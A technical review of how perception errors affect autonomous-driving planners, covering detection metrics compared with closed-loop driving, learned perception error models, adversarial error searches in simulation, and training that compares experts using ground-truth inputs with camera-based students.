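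Ten drivers also judged 258 pairs of scenes on which the utility metric disagreed with other metrics. They agreed with the utility metric in 61% of the pairs where it disagreed with the divergence and 82% of those where it disagreed with the nuScenes Detection Score. The metric needs a planner with explicit utilities, which many end-to-end systems lack. It was adapted to Philion and colleagues' planner by using path probabilities as utilities, but scores from different planners are not comparable.

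### Testing the metrics in closed-loop driving

A metric that agrees with human opinion may not predict crashes. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) noted in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* that no earlier paper on planner-centred metrics had compared them with average precision as predictors of driving performance, and ran that comparison in CARLA.

The experiment used eight lidar detector designs, each saved halfway through training and at the end, which gave 16 detectors of varying quality. Each detector passed its boxes to the same tracker and the same planner, PlanT, a network that reads object boxes instead of a BEV grid. The planner received the true lane and traffic-light states, so only the detection of road users varied. Each detector drove the routes of Longest6, the predecessor of Longest6 v2.

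For the planner-centred measure, Schreier and colleagues ran PlanT on both the true and the detected boxes at every moment, then calculated the average distance between the two paths and the distance between their end points. Their other metrics included a version of average precision that gives more credit for accurate headings. The table shows how strongly each metric correlated with driving results across the 16 detectors, where 1 is a perfect linear relation.

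| Metric | With driving score | With number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average path difference | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision with heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| End-point difference | 0.703 | 0.653 |

All the metrics were useful, and the standard ones were at least as good as the planner-centred ones. The metrics took about four minutes per detector to calculate, while the driving test took three days. The nuScenes Detection Score did better partly because it matches boxes by the distance between their centres instead of by overlap, but its position, size, heading and speed terms contributed more. Without those terms, its correlation with the driving score was 0.82.

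Average precision weighted by inverse distance, which counts nearby objects more, had a correlation of 0.955 with collisions, the highest in the study. Its correlation with the driving score was lower than that of ordinary average precision. Schreier and colleagues suggest that many collisions happen when the detector misses a road user directly ahead, but that the weighting favours defensive driving, which completes less of the route.

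The planner-centred measure probably did worse partly because it ignores the direction of a path difference. A plan to stop two metres too early behind a queue gets the same score as a plan to stop two metres too late, inside the last car. This measure differs from open-loop path error, which compares the planned path with a human's. Wang and colleagues note that earlier studies had found open-loop path error to be a poor predictor of how well a planner drives.

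With only 16 detectors, the gaps in the first column could easily be due to chance. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.78 runs from about 0.47 to 0.92, and for 0.85 from 0.62 to 0.95. These intervals are too narrow, because the 16 detectors are eight pairs, each sharing a design. The gap for collisions, 0.90 against 0.77, is larger, but the intervals overlap there too.

Schreier and colleagues also calculated the detection metrics on scenes from each detector's own drives. Researchers normally compare detectors on a fixed recording, and those scores may predict driving performance less well. Schreier and colleagues warn that a different planner might depend on different information. All their detectors used lidar, so the study does not cover the large errors in distance estimates from cameras.

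Schreier and colleagues did not test the planning KL divergence, sensitivity weighting or the utility metric. Their result probably has some bearing on the divergence, which is related to the measure they used. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) derives the relation for a planner that outputs a single path. If the probability around each planned point is a bell curve of width h, two points d metres apart have a divergence of d²/(2h²). For such a planner, the divergence is essentially a squared path difference, so it does not show the direction of the difference either. A planner that spreads its probability over several possible paths can behave differently, and the utility metric is less closely related to what they measured.

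### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A later comparison supports the nuScenes Detection Score over average precision but includes no planner-centred metric. The comparison builds on a safety rule from *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), which requires a predicted box to cover the whole object as seen from the car and to be no farther away than the object. A detector could satisfy this rule by placing every box just in front of the car, but the car would then never move, so the rule is only useful alongside an accuracy score.

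Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, turn the rule into a score by multiplying the share of the object that the box covers by the true distance divided by the predicted distance, capped at 1. A box that covers 90% of a lorry and places its near side at 22 metres instead of 20 scores 0.9 × 20/22, or 0.82. A box that places it at 18 metres gets no distance penalty. They average these scores into a safety score, then average that with the nuScenes Detection Score. The table gives each metric's correlation with the collision rate in the group's earlier closed-loop simulation.

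| Metric | Correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.699 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.806 |
| Safety score alone | 0.814 |
| Both scores combined | 0.925 |

The combined score did best, but its developers ran the test themselves. The result fits the finding by Schreier and colleagues that errors near the car matter most for collisions. The safety score also lowered the ranking of some detectors that do well on the usual metrics, including BEVFusion.

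The 2026 study also tested whether training on safety-relevant errors improves a planner. The researchers retrained SparseDrive with an extra penalty that emphasises the parts of each object nearest the self-driving car. For another car 4.5 metres long and centred 10 metres ahead, the strongest version gives the near end a weight of 2.8 and the far end 0.4. Averaged over ten training runs, SparseDrive's open-loop collision rate on nuScenes fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while its nuScenes Detection Score fell slightly, from 0.524 to 0.515. The collision rate fell by nearly 30%, but this amounts to about two frames in 6,000, and the test was open-loop.

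Other recent metrics score errors by geometry, without using a planner. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes counting only objects that are visible and relevant to planning, and matching boxes by their corners, because the clearance around an object depends on its edges. *EPSM* (2025) combines object and lane errors in one safety score. On an accident dataset, this score identified critical errors that precision and recall missed.

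Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express each error as the braking it would demand. For a false detection, they calculate the deceleration needed to avoid the imaginary object:

a = (v − v_f)² / (2 × (R − (v − v_f) × t))

Here v is the car's speed, v_f the false object's speed, R the distance to it and t the reaction time. Multiplying the average deceleration by how long the false detection lasts gives the speed the car would lose unnecessarily. One false object stayed about 20 metres ahead of a car for 19 seconds. It required only mild braking at any moment, but the total speed loss was 7.2 metres per second. For a missed object, the measure is the hardest braking the car would have needed while the detector was missing it.

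These measures can reverse a ranking based on error counts. On nuScenes, the detector CenterPoint produced more false cars than MEGVII with the AB3DMOT tracker (40,172 against 36,239), but CenterPoint's false cars required a third less unnecessary braking in total because they generally did not last as long. BEVFusion's false cars required about a tenth as much as either detector's, but its missed cars had the highest total braking demand of the three.

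Depending on the detector, dataset and type of error, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error. Even the remainder overstates the danger, because the calculation does not use lanes or a map. About 90% of the missed cars on nuScenes that it rated critical were not in the self-driving car's path, and were typically more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures to find cases worth examining, but say the measures cannot replace closed-loop tests.

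## Testing planners with simulated perception errors

To see how perception errors affect a planner in a closed loop, testers need a simulator that produces them. One option is to render camera images and lidar readings and run the real detector on them. This takes a lot of computation, and a detector trained on real images may make different mistakes on rendered ones. The cheaper option is to start from the simulator's true list of objects and add mistakes to it with a perception error model:

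perceived scene = model(true scene) ≈ detector(sensors(true scene))

The learned error model EMPERROR produces about 190 scenes per second on a Titan Xp graphics card, compared with 1.7 frames per second for BEVFormer on a V100. Testers can also use an error model to hide one pedestrian for exactly half a second without changing anything else, or have a program search for rare errors that cause a crash.

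The value of the test depends on how realistic the simulated errors are. According to Piazzoni and colleagues' summary of their work, Craig Innes and Subramanian Ramamoorthy argue that a simulator does not need photorealistic images if the errors reaching the planner have the same distribution as real ones. This condition is hard to meet because real errors depend on both the scene and what the detector reported a moment earlier.

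### An error model built from recordings

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues wrote a perception error model by hand in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), then learned one from nuScenes in *PEM* (2023). To learn it, they replayed the dataset's recorded sensor data through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and compared the detected objects with the labelled ones.

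One study divided the area around the car into 30-degree sectors and 10-metre rings, and separated objects into four levels of visibility. For each combination of sector, ring and visibility level, it estimated seven numbers. Five describe the errors in distance and direction. The other two are the probability that a detected object stays detected at the next step and the probability that a missed object becomes detected.

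Those two probabilities let the model produce realistic gaps in detection. Suppose that at each half-second step, a detected object stays detected with probability 0.9 and a missed one becomes detected with probability 0.3. The detector then reports the object 75% of the time, and an average gap lasts 1.7 seconds. If every step had an independent 75% chance of detection, an average gap would last only 0.7 seconds.

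Piazzoni and colleagues built three versions of the model, one for a front camera, one for lidar, and one for camera, lidar and radar together. Apollo then drove three scenarios in the SVL simulator, 500 times with each version. The table shows how often the car came within a metre of the pedestrian or vehicle, which they consider as serious as a collision.

| Scenario | Camera | Lidar | All sensors |
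|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera version detected the crossing pedestrian about as often as the other two. It failed because it got the pedestrian's position wrong, so Apollo did not predict the collision. Comparing only detection rates would not have revealed this error. With both hazards present, the car drove more slowly, which probably explains why the camera version did better than it did with the pedestrian alone.

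The camera result applies to one front camera and Apollo's software, so it is weak evidence about a six-camera system such as BEVFormer. The model also only changes or removes real objects, so it never adds false ones. Piazzoni and colleagues note that full validation would require driving a real car, and that matching the size and distribution of the errors is easier but less convincing.

### Adding one kind of error at a time

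Tests that leave out false detections can miss much of the effect of perception errors on a planner. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) gave nuPlan's rule-based PDM-Closed planner objects from two detector settings, one using more compute than the other. The choice of setting changed the planner's safety loss in 45 recorded situations, but in only 6 when the false detections were removed. Each false detection was a stationary object on the road, which may be especially disruptive, and the planner was not tested in a closed loop.

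*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki et al., 2025) compared several kinds of error in closed-loop driving. The simulated car had to cross a one-way street through gaps between five other cars travelling at up to 54 km/h. About 1% of the 8,695 simulations with ordinary sensor noise ended in a collision. Another 9,661 simulations included an added error.

| Added error | Collision odds compared with ordinary runs |
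|---|---|
| One car missing | 5.2 times |
| Part of the view blocked | 4.9 times |
| Detected positions rotated around the car | 2.5 times |
| One nonexistent car | 2.2 times |
| Delayed perception | 1.8 times |
| All distances wrong by the same proportion | 1.5 times (could be chance) |

Effects varied widely within these averages. A delay of 0.29 seconds, in which a crossing car at full speed travels 4.4 metres, had no clear effect, while a delay of 0.58 seconds (8.7 metres) tripled the odds. Rotating positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, but rotating them to the left made no clear difference, probably because all the traffic came from the left. Removing or inventing the third car lowered the odds to about a quarter. The ranking may therefore differ at another junction.

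The study also reports that the added errors reduced the average minimum distance to other cars from 8.6 to 7.0 metres, but the errors cannot explain this result. In half of the test conditions, the program decided once per run whether to add an error, with probabilities from 1% to 50%, so only about 18% of those runs contained one. The average distance in this group still fell by 1.73 metres. If the errors caused the whole fall, the affected runs would have lost an average of about 9.5 metres, more than the original 8.6. The two sets of runs probably differed in some other way. The collision results look sounder, since errors with a probability of 1% or 5% did not raise the odds of a collision.

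### Crashes with a high detection score

Random errors rarely produce the worst case. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) therefore searched for errors that make a planner crash in the CARLA simulator while keeping the nuScenes Detection Score as high as possible.

They first tried to make the system robust. They trained an error model on BEVFusion's output and adjusted the system until it had no collisions in 100 random draws from that model in each of five scenarios. The search then worked in two phases:

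1. The program hides one vehicle for the whole drive. If the car crashes, the program shortens the gap in detection as far as it can while the crash still happens.
2. The program restores some of the missing detections, with small position and heading errors. It keeps a change if the detection score rises and the car still crashes.

The table shows the errors this search found when maximising the nuScenes Detection Score. The first three scenarios used an optimisation-based planner, and the other two used a simpler planner that follows its lane and adjusts its speed to the car ahead.

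| Scenario | Missed detections | Average position error | nuScenes Detection Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 1 of 390 | 0.06 m | 0.98 |
| Right turn | 27 of 627 | 0.02 m | 0.97 |
| Overtaking a stationary vehicle | 22 of 728 | 0.10 m | 0.96 |
| Following a vehicle that overtakes another | 67 of 682 | 0.00 m | 0.94 |
| Following a vehicle at constant speed | 148 of 475 | 0.06 m | 0.81 |

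On a score that covers only cars, most of the errors that the searches found scored higher than BEVFusion does on 99% of nuScenes scenes. Average scores don't reflect the danger because the search puts the errors at the moments when the car is close to the vehicle it will hit. Sadeghi and colleagues noticed that the search often moves a vehicle's detected position a little further at each time step, which probably causes errors in the tracker's speed estimates. If the position shifts by another 0.2 metres every tenth of a second, the vehicle appears to move 2 metres per second faster or slower than it does.

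These results do not show how often such crashes would happen. The individual error sequences were fairly likely under the error model, but Sadeghi and colleagues could not calculate the total probability of all the sequences that cause a crash. When they added small random changes to the errors, most crashes disappeared while the detection scores stayed high, so each failure occurs only within a narrow range of errors. However, 100 draws without a crash only show that the crash rate is probably below 3%.

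### How EMPERROR learns a detector's mistakes

Sadeghi and colleagues used an error model that treats each object separately, so it cannot add a duplicate detection behind a real van or turn a whole row of parked cars the wrong way. EMPERROR, by Hanselmann and colleagues, models errors across the whole scene and also produces false detections.

The network that simulates perception errors learns from a detector's output on nuScenes scenes that the detector had not seen in training. For each scene, the network receives the true objects and map and is trained to output the boxes that the detector reported. It starts with one query for each real object and 128 extra queries that can become false detections. The queries exchange information with each other and with the map, so the error for one car can depend on a lorry that hides it.

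The same true scene can lead to different detections, depending on things the object list leaves out, such as glare. The network therefore gives each query a code, z, of 32 numbers that determines the error. It has three parts:

- The prior encoder uses the true scene to predict an average μ and a spread σ for each number in the code.
- The decoder turns the true scene and the codes into boxes.
- The posterior encoder, needed only in training, also receives the detector's real boxes and estimates which codes would reproduce them.

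The training loss is

loss = box error + β × divergence(posterior codes, prior codes)

The first term makes the decoder's boxes match the detector's. The second makes the prior encoder's codes resemble those based on the real boxes, so testers can later sample realistic errors using only the true scene.

EMPERROR matched the precision of the BEVFormer detector more closely than the better of two simpler models did, with a mismatch of 0.046 against 0.068, where 0 is a perfect match. Its mismatch for speed errors was 0.044 against 0.145, but it was slightly worse than one of the simpler models on heading errors (0.069 against 0.061). Removing the queries for false detections raised the precision mismatch for another detector, DETR3D, from 0.038 to 0.051.

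### Searching for a collision

Hanselmann and colleagues used EMPERROR to test a small planner that takes object boxes, the true map, the car's speed and a driving command as input and outputs a three-second path. They trained a separate copy on each detector's output, so each copy had already learned from imperfect boxes.

For each scene, the search starts from the average code, z = μ, and changes the codes step by step to increase

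cost = −(smallest distance from the planned path to a real object) + λ × Σ log p(z)

The first term rises as the planned path gets closer to an object. The planner receives the faulty boxes, but the program measures distance to the true objects. Because every part of the calculation is differentiable, the program can compute which change to the codes raises the cost fastest. It takes up to 100 steps and checks for a collision after each one. It makes up to five attempts per scene, and each new attempt ignores the object the previous one targeted.

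Without limits, the search could produce absurd errors, such as a detector that misses every car. The second cost term therefore penalises unlikely codes, and the program keeps every number in a code within κ standard deviations of its average:

μ − κσ ≤ z ≤ μ + κσ

The table shows the share of scenes in which the planned path hits something.

| Detector | Real detections | Simulated, no search | Search, κ = 1 | Search, κ = 2 | Search, κ = 3 |
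|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

The first two columns are close, which is good evidence that the simulated boxes affect this planner much as the real ones do. For BEVFormer, the path error was also close, at 1.25 metres with real detections and 1.24 with simulated ones. At κ = 3, the search raised the collision rate by 85% compared with the simulated boxes. The induced errors mostly changed the planned speed, for example by making the car accelerate or brake suddenly in stationary traffic.

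The limit of three standard deviations still allows very unlikely codes. A single number from a bell curve falls within that range 99.7% of the time, but each code has 32 numbers. In a random draw, their squared deviations, measured in standard deviations, add up to about 32. If the search pushed all of them to the limit, the sum would be 288, which a random draw would practically never reach. The penalty on unlikely codes discourages this. For DETR3D, Hanselmann and colleagues also found that the errors behind the collisions were about as large as the detector's real errors on the same recordings, or smaller. This suggests that the errors are realistic in size, but it does not show that the detector would make them in that combination.

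The 6.20% is a worst-case figure because it counts every scene in which the search found a collision, however rare the error. It does not estimate how often BEVFormer would cause a crash. The test is also open-loop, so the planner cannot correct its path and a driver behind cannot react to needless braking. The three-second path also leaves out failures that take longer to develop.

The table also doesn't show how much of the original 3.20% comes from perception, because it has no result for the same planner with the true boxes. The planner itself may have caused some of those collisions. The experiment tests one simple planner that takes only boxes as input, so the results may not apply to UniAD or PARA-Drive, which use BEV features. Hanselmann and colleagues name features as a next step.

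### Errors in the features

A tester can simulate a missed cyclist by deleting it from a list of boxes, but BEV features have no separate entry for the cyclist. Tests of end-to-end planners therefore often corrupt the inputs instead. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), for example, added snow and blur to the images and noise to the car's estimated motion. With snow, UniAD had a collision rate of 0.97%, which fell to 0.84% when the network adapted itself during the test. Such tests include the whole network, but the tester cannot choose which object it misses.

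*Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test closer to an error model. The planner receives traffic elements, such as traffic lights, as part of its BEV input. The researchers shifted the estimated distance of these elements, removed some and added false ones, and the planner's NAVSIM results worsened only gradually. However, the errors were random and did not involve road users.

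Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, added noise inside the network. In UniAD, they disturbed the input to each of the five modules. For each input, they looked for the small disturbance that most increased the total training loss over all five tasks, then trained the network to perform well despite it:

minimise over weights θ: average of [ maximum over small noise δ of loss(θ, δ) ]

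Training also adjusted the weight of each task according to how its loss had recently changed. On nuScenes, the trained networks withstood attacks 5 to 10% better than networks trained with other adversarial methods. In CARLA, they also handled natural image corruption better. The adversarial noise is a worst case within a size limit and does not imitate BEVFormer's mistakes. A real error, such as a missed pedestrian, may change the features by more than the limit allows and in a more specific way.

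### Training planners on simulated errors

Researchers who develop driving policies in simulators usually assume ideal perception, according to *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025). A planner trained that way has not been exposed to flickering or misplaced objects. There is still little evidence for the obvious remedy of adding such errors during training.

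Song, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Shake the Wheel*, built MomAD on SparseDrive, the planner without a dense grid. During training, they disturb the features of detected road users and map elements, and a small network learns to remove the disturbance before planning. MomAD also chooses the candidate path closest to its previous one and reuses information from earlier plans. On nuScenes turns, its collision rate over six seconds was 26% lower than SparseDrive's, and its success rate on Bench2Drive was up to 16.3% higher. These gains are for the complete system, so the contribution of training on disturbed features is unclear. The turning test has only 680 samples from 17 scenes.

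Training on a degraded top-down view can make a planner more cautious as well as more robust. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) trained driving policies by reinforcement learning, first on a true top-down view and then on a degraded one. When one policy switched to the degraded view, its collision rate fell sharply, to between 31% and 48%. It also drove much more conservatively and covered much shorter distances, so part of the drop may be due to less driving.

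A planner can also use simulated errors while it drives. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes a network that learns which observation errors are likely to cause a crash at a junction. The planner samples several of these errors for the current traffic and accounts for them when choosing an action. This covers more possible failures than training against a single worst case, but the planner can account only for the kinds of error the network learned to produce.

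## Learned perception compared with ground-truth inputs

Researchers can also remove perception errors by giving a planner ground-truth input, then compare its driving with driving based on learned perception. In an input swap, they keep the same planner and change only its input, so any difference in driving comes mainly from perception. Other researchers compare an expert, which drives using the true state of the scene, with a student, a sensor-based network trained to imitate it. The student usually has a different planner and was trained differently, so the gap between their scores includes much more than perception errors.

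### Exchanging the inputs of PLUTO and VAD

*Bench2Drive-Plan* swapped the inputs of two planners, giving VAD's learned queries to PLUTO's planner and the true scene to VAD's planner. PLUTO, designed for nuPlan, normally receives the true positions, sizes and speeds of up to 64 road users over the past two seconds, along with the lanes and a set of candidate lines for the car to follow. VAD plans from queries that gather features from a camera-based BEV grid. The table shows driving scores on Bench2Drive's 220 routes.

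| Planner | Learned features | True scene | Gain from true scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLUTO | 61.37 | 64.74 | 3.37 |
| VAD | 44.31 | 48.76 | 4.45 |

Replacing VAD's planner with PLUTO's raised the score by 17 points with learned features and by 16 with ground-truth inputs. Switching from learned features to ground-truth inputs raised it by about a quarter as much. The developers conclude that ground-truth inputs have no large inherent advantage in this setting.

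The gains from the true scene may be partly chance. The developers do not report how much scores vary between training runs, but in *PlanT 2.0* (2025), another planner with true inputs had a driving score on the same routes with a standard deviation of 1.7 points across three training runs. If PLUTO and VAD vary as much, the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so gains of 3.4 and 4.5 points are not clearly distinguishable from zero.

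VAD's baseline score is also uncertain. It is 38.65 in the benchmark's main results but 44.31 in the swap experiment, where the developers re-evaluated VAD with the study's perception module. This 5.7-point difference is larger than VAD's gain from ground-truth inputs.

The swap also changed more than the inputs. PLUTO plans eight seconds ahead with the true scene but only three with VAD's features.

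The cars' low speed probably also reduced the effect of perception errors. The controller in these tests cuts the throttle above 5 metres per second. With a half-second reaction time and braking at 6 m/s², a car at that speed stops in 4.6 metres, compared with 26 metres at 15 metres per second. Detecting a pedestrian half a second late at 5 metres per second adds only 2.5 metres to the stopping distance.

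### Improving VAD without changing its perception

To find out why PLUTO's planner did much better than VAD's with the same learned features, the developers changed it towards VAD's design one step at a time. Removing the candidate lines lowered its driving score from 61.37 to 60.01, and replacing its method of predicting other road users' movements with VAD's lowered it to 58.39. The remaining 14-point gap came from how VAD turns its features into a path and how it is trained to do so.

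They then made three changes to VAD itself:

- The original VAD predicts how far the car moves in each time step and adds up the movements, so an error in the first step shifts every later position. The new version predicts the positions directly.
- VAD outputs six paths, one for each driving command, but only the path for the current command has a target in training. The original loss averages the error over all six, which makes it one-sixth as large as an average over the correct path. The developers corrected this, which gave planning more weight relative to perception during training.
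- VAD's planner attends to every object and map query, including those that match nothing real. The new version ignores queries with a confidence below 0.5.

| Version of VAD | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Original, learned features | 44.31 |
| Original planner, true scene | 48.76 |
| Direct positions | 47.48 |
| Direct positions and larger planning loss | 51.42 |
| Direct positions and confidence filter | 50.53 |
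| All three changes | 56.38 |

With all three changes, VAD drove better from learned features than the original planner did from the true scene. The improved planner was not tested with the true scene, so it is unknown how much perception errors still worsen its driving.

The confidence filter raised the driving score, even though it would keep a half-hidden pedestrian detected with a confidence of 0.4 from reaching the planner. This is probably because most of VAD's hundreds of object queries match nothing in an ordinary scene, so the filter removes far more clutter than useful information.

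### True inputs in an unsuitable format

Two other planners in the benchmark take a top-down image of the true scene as input, which is close to an error-free BEV grid. The image extends 30 metres from the car in each direction, with pixels 20 centimetres wide. BEV-RGB receives it as a colour image in which colours distinguish types of object and paler shapes show earlier positions. BEV-Mask receives it as 38 black-and-white channels, such as one for the road and five for pedestrians at different times. Both planners use the same image network and training objective, but BEV-RGB scored 51.10 and BEV-Mask 41.30.

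The image network was pretrained on ordinary photographs, which may explain part of BEV-RGB's advantage. BEV-RGB also receives 21 past and present frames, while BEV-Mask receives five. Both networks average their features over the whole image before predicting a path, which probably blurs the positions of small objects. A ground-truth grid therefore does not guarantee good driving if the network processes it poorly.

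The format of the lane map mattered even more for Diffusion Planner, which generates paths by gradually removing noise. It represents each lane with 20 points, however long the lane is. On a 200-metre lane, the points are more than 10 metres apart, so the planner receives little detail about the road near the car. In Bench2Drive, 22.3% of lanes are longer than 100 metres, compared with 5.0% in nuPlan. Cropping the lanes to the area around the car before placing the points raised Diffusion Planner's driving score from 37.80 to 58.78, even though both maps were correct.

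Training also makes a large difference when the inputs stay the same. CaRL, a planner by Jaeger and colleagues, reads a true top-down map and learns from its own driving. Its driving score on Longest6 v2 rose from 31 to 64 when they increased its training from 10 million to 300 million simulated steps and used larger batches.

### Adding camera images to the true scene

Learned features might compete with ground-truth inputs because images contain information that a list of objects and lanes leaves out. *Bench2Drive-Plan* tested this by adding a front camera image to five planners that already received the ground-truth scene. One of the five, InstructDriver, is a language model that receives the scene as text. The table gives driving scores on Bench2Drive and PDM scores out of 100 on NAVSIM.

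| Planner | Bench2Drive | With camera | NAVSIM | With camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLUTO | 64.74 | 62.60 | 87.88 | 89.49 |
| Diffusion Planner | 58.78 | 58.05 | 87.51 | 88.36 |
| InstructDriver | 57.16 | 57.10 | 77.66 | 77.19 |
| BEV-RGB | 51.10 | 48.30 | 76.65 | 75.46 |
| BEV-Mask | 41.30 | 41.76 | 64.14 | 71.02 |

Adding the image improved three of the five planners on NAVSIM but did not help on Bench2Drive. Real images can show things that labels omit, such as brake lights or where a pedestrian is looking, while Bench2Drive's CARLA scenes probably contain fewer of these clues. The test may understate what images can add, because the network compresses the entire image into one vector before the planner uses it.

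On NAVSIM, PLUTO with ground-truth inputs scored about four points higher than PARA-Drive and TransFuser, two sensor-based systems that each scored 84.0. Its advantage came mainly from staying on the road and making progress, and its collision score was slightly lower than theirs. Newer sensor-based planners such as VeteranAD (90.2) and DriveSuprim (93.5) scored higher than PLUTO despite their imperfect perception.

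### Replacing one input at a time

Swapping one of a planner's inputs can give a misleading result if the planner ignores that input. *Privileged to Predicted* (Özsüer, Akgün and Güney, 2023) reports such a case in Roach, a planner that learned by driving in CARLA with a ground-truth top-down map. The map has separate channels for the road, lane lines, vehicles, pedestrians, stop zones at traffic lights, and the desired route, which is the strip of road the car should follow.

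In the first experiment, predictions from three cameras replaced the road and lane channels, and Roach was not retrained. New versions were also trained with other changes to the input. The table gives driving scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Input | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Everything true | 0.778 |
| Predicted road and lane lines | 0.729 |
| No road or lane lines | 0.868 |
| True red-light signal instead of stop zones | 0.747 |
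| Predicted red-light signal | 0.659 |
| Predicted route | 0.484 |
| Heat map of the next target point instead of the route | 0.018 |

Predicted roads and lanes lowered the score by only 0.05, much less than the standard deviation of 0.19 across three runs. The planner that received no roads or lanes had the highest average score. Roach was following the route strip, so errors in the road map hardly mattered. When Özsüer and colleagues replaced the route strip with a heat map of the next target point, the planner almost completely failed, even though its other inputs were all ground truth.

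Every test kept the ground-truth vehicles and pedestrians because the network could not predict them well enough. Its predictions overlapped the true shapes by 40.3% for vehicles and 1.3% for pedestrians. The experiment therefore leaves out errors in detecting vehicles and pedestrians, which are the perception errors most likely to cause a collision.

The network's good scores on recordings did not carry over to driving. Its road overlap was 92.4% on recorded scenes, but its predictions became much worse when Roach, early in its training, drove into positions that the recordings did not contain. A planner with ground-truth inputs avoids this problem because its map stays correct wherever it drives.

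### Learning by cheating

Training a sensor-based planner directly is difficult because it has to learn to perceive the scene and to drive at the same time. *Learning by Cheating* (2019) splits the problem into two stages. In the first, an agent learns to drive using ground-truth input, which consists of the true road layout and the positions of all road users. In the second, this agent acts as the expert that trains a student, which receives only camera images. The expert "cheats" by using ground-truth information that the finished student does not need.

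An expert can also label situations that arise from the student's own driving. If the student drifts towards the kerb in the simulator, the expert can calculate the correct path from that position.

Many recent student models learn from PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert that reads details of upcoming hazards from the simulator. According to *DriveLM* (2023), PDM-Lite uses a detailed map to turn target points up to 200 metres apart into a dense route. It then predicts other road users' movements over the next two seconds, in steps of a twentieth of a second, by assuming that each keeps the same steering and acceleration. A car-following formula sets the target speed, and a simple model converts it into throttle and brake commands.

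PDM-Lite can solve all 38 hazard types in CARLA 2.0, but engineers have to tune its settings by hand for different hazards, according to *PlanRL* (2026). PDM-Lite scored 97.0 on Bench2Drive but only 73 on Longest6 v2, which has longer routes.

### Limiting the expert to what the student can see

An expert planner that drives well can still provide poor training examples. Suppose PDM-Lite brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van because it has the pedestrian's true position. The student is trained to brake in response to an image that shows the van but not the pedestrian, so it may learn to brake for parked vans or to disregard the example.

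*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) changes PDM-Lite to reduce such mismatches. The new expert, also called LEAD, ignores road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view, and its visibility limits depend on weather and time of day. It drives more slowly in darkness and heavy rain. It brakes for visible hazards nearby, even when exact speeds indicate that the car will narrowly miss them. When it turns across traffic, it treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are, which leaves more room.

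They then trained the same student network, TransFuser++, on the same amount of driving from each expert. TransFuser++ combines camera images and lidar into BEV features. The table shows its driving scores and the effect of two later changes.

| Student | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PDM-Lite | 22.51 | 83.56 |
| Trained on LEAD | 34.05 | 84.94 |
| With the target point read alongside the scene | 40.70 | 87.26 |
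| With three target points instead of one | 42.13 | 89.29 |

Training on LEAD raised the student's score on Longest6 v2 by half, although the two experts both scored 73 on that benchmark. The student's sensors had not changed, so part of the apparent perception gap between expert and student came from demonstrations that the student could not follow.

The next two changes concern the route. PDM-Lite has a dense path to follow, while TransFuser++ receives only the next target point. The original network added this point after processing the BEV features, so it tended to steer straight at the point and ignore traffic in between. Nguyen and colleagues gave the network the point together with the BEV features, and then added the previous and following target points. The car collided less often, but it also left its route more often because the target point no longer pulled it back as strongly.

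Their final student, TransFuser v6, also has more training data, radar and a larger image network. It scored 95.2 on Bench2Drive, close to PDM-Lite's 97.0, and its success rate there was 86.8%, against 92.3% for PDM-Lite and 96.6% for LEAD. It scored 62 on Longest6 v2. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to imitation learning itself, because small mistakes build up and the student has not learned to recover from leaving the route. They did not test this explanation by giving the student the true scene.

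### What lidar and radar add

Changing a student's sensors shows perception's effect more clearly, because the planner and demonstrations stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues trained TransFuser v6 with several sets of sensors. Every version in this table except the last uses the smaller image network.

| Sensors | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success rate | Longest6 v2 driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
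| Cameras all around | 91.6 | 79.5% | 43 |
| Cameras and lidar | 94.7 | 85.6% | 52 |
| Cameras and radar | 94.2 | 85.3% | 52 |
| Cameras, lidar and radar | 95.0 | 84.3% | 54 |
| Front cameras only (140°), lidar and radar | 94.7 | 82.1% | 57 |
| The same sensors, larger image network | 95.2 | 86.8% | 62 |

Adding either lidar or radar raised the Longest6 v2 score by nine points, and adding both made little further difference. Lidar and radar measure distance directly, whereas estimating distance is the main weakness of cameras. The radar result varied less across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 1 point compared with 7 for lidar. The car scored slightly higher on Longest6 v2 with only front cameras than with cameras all around, although the difference is within the variation between runs.

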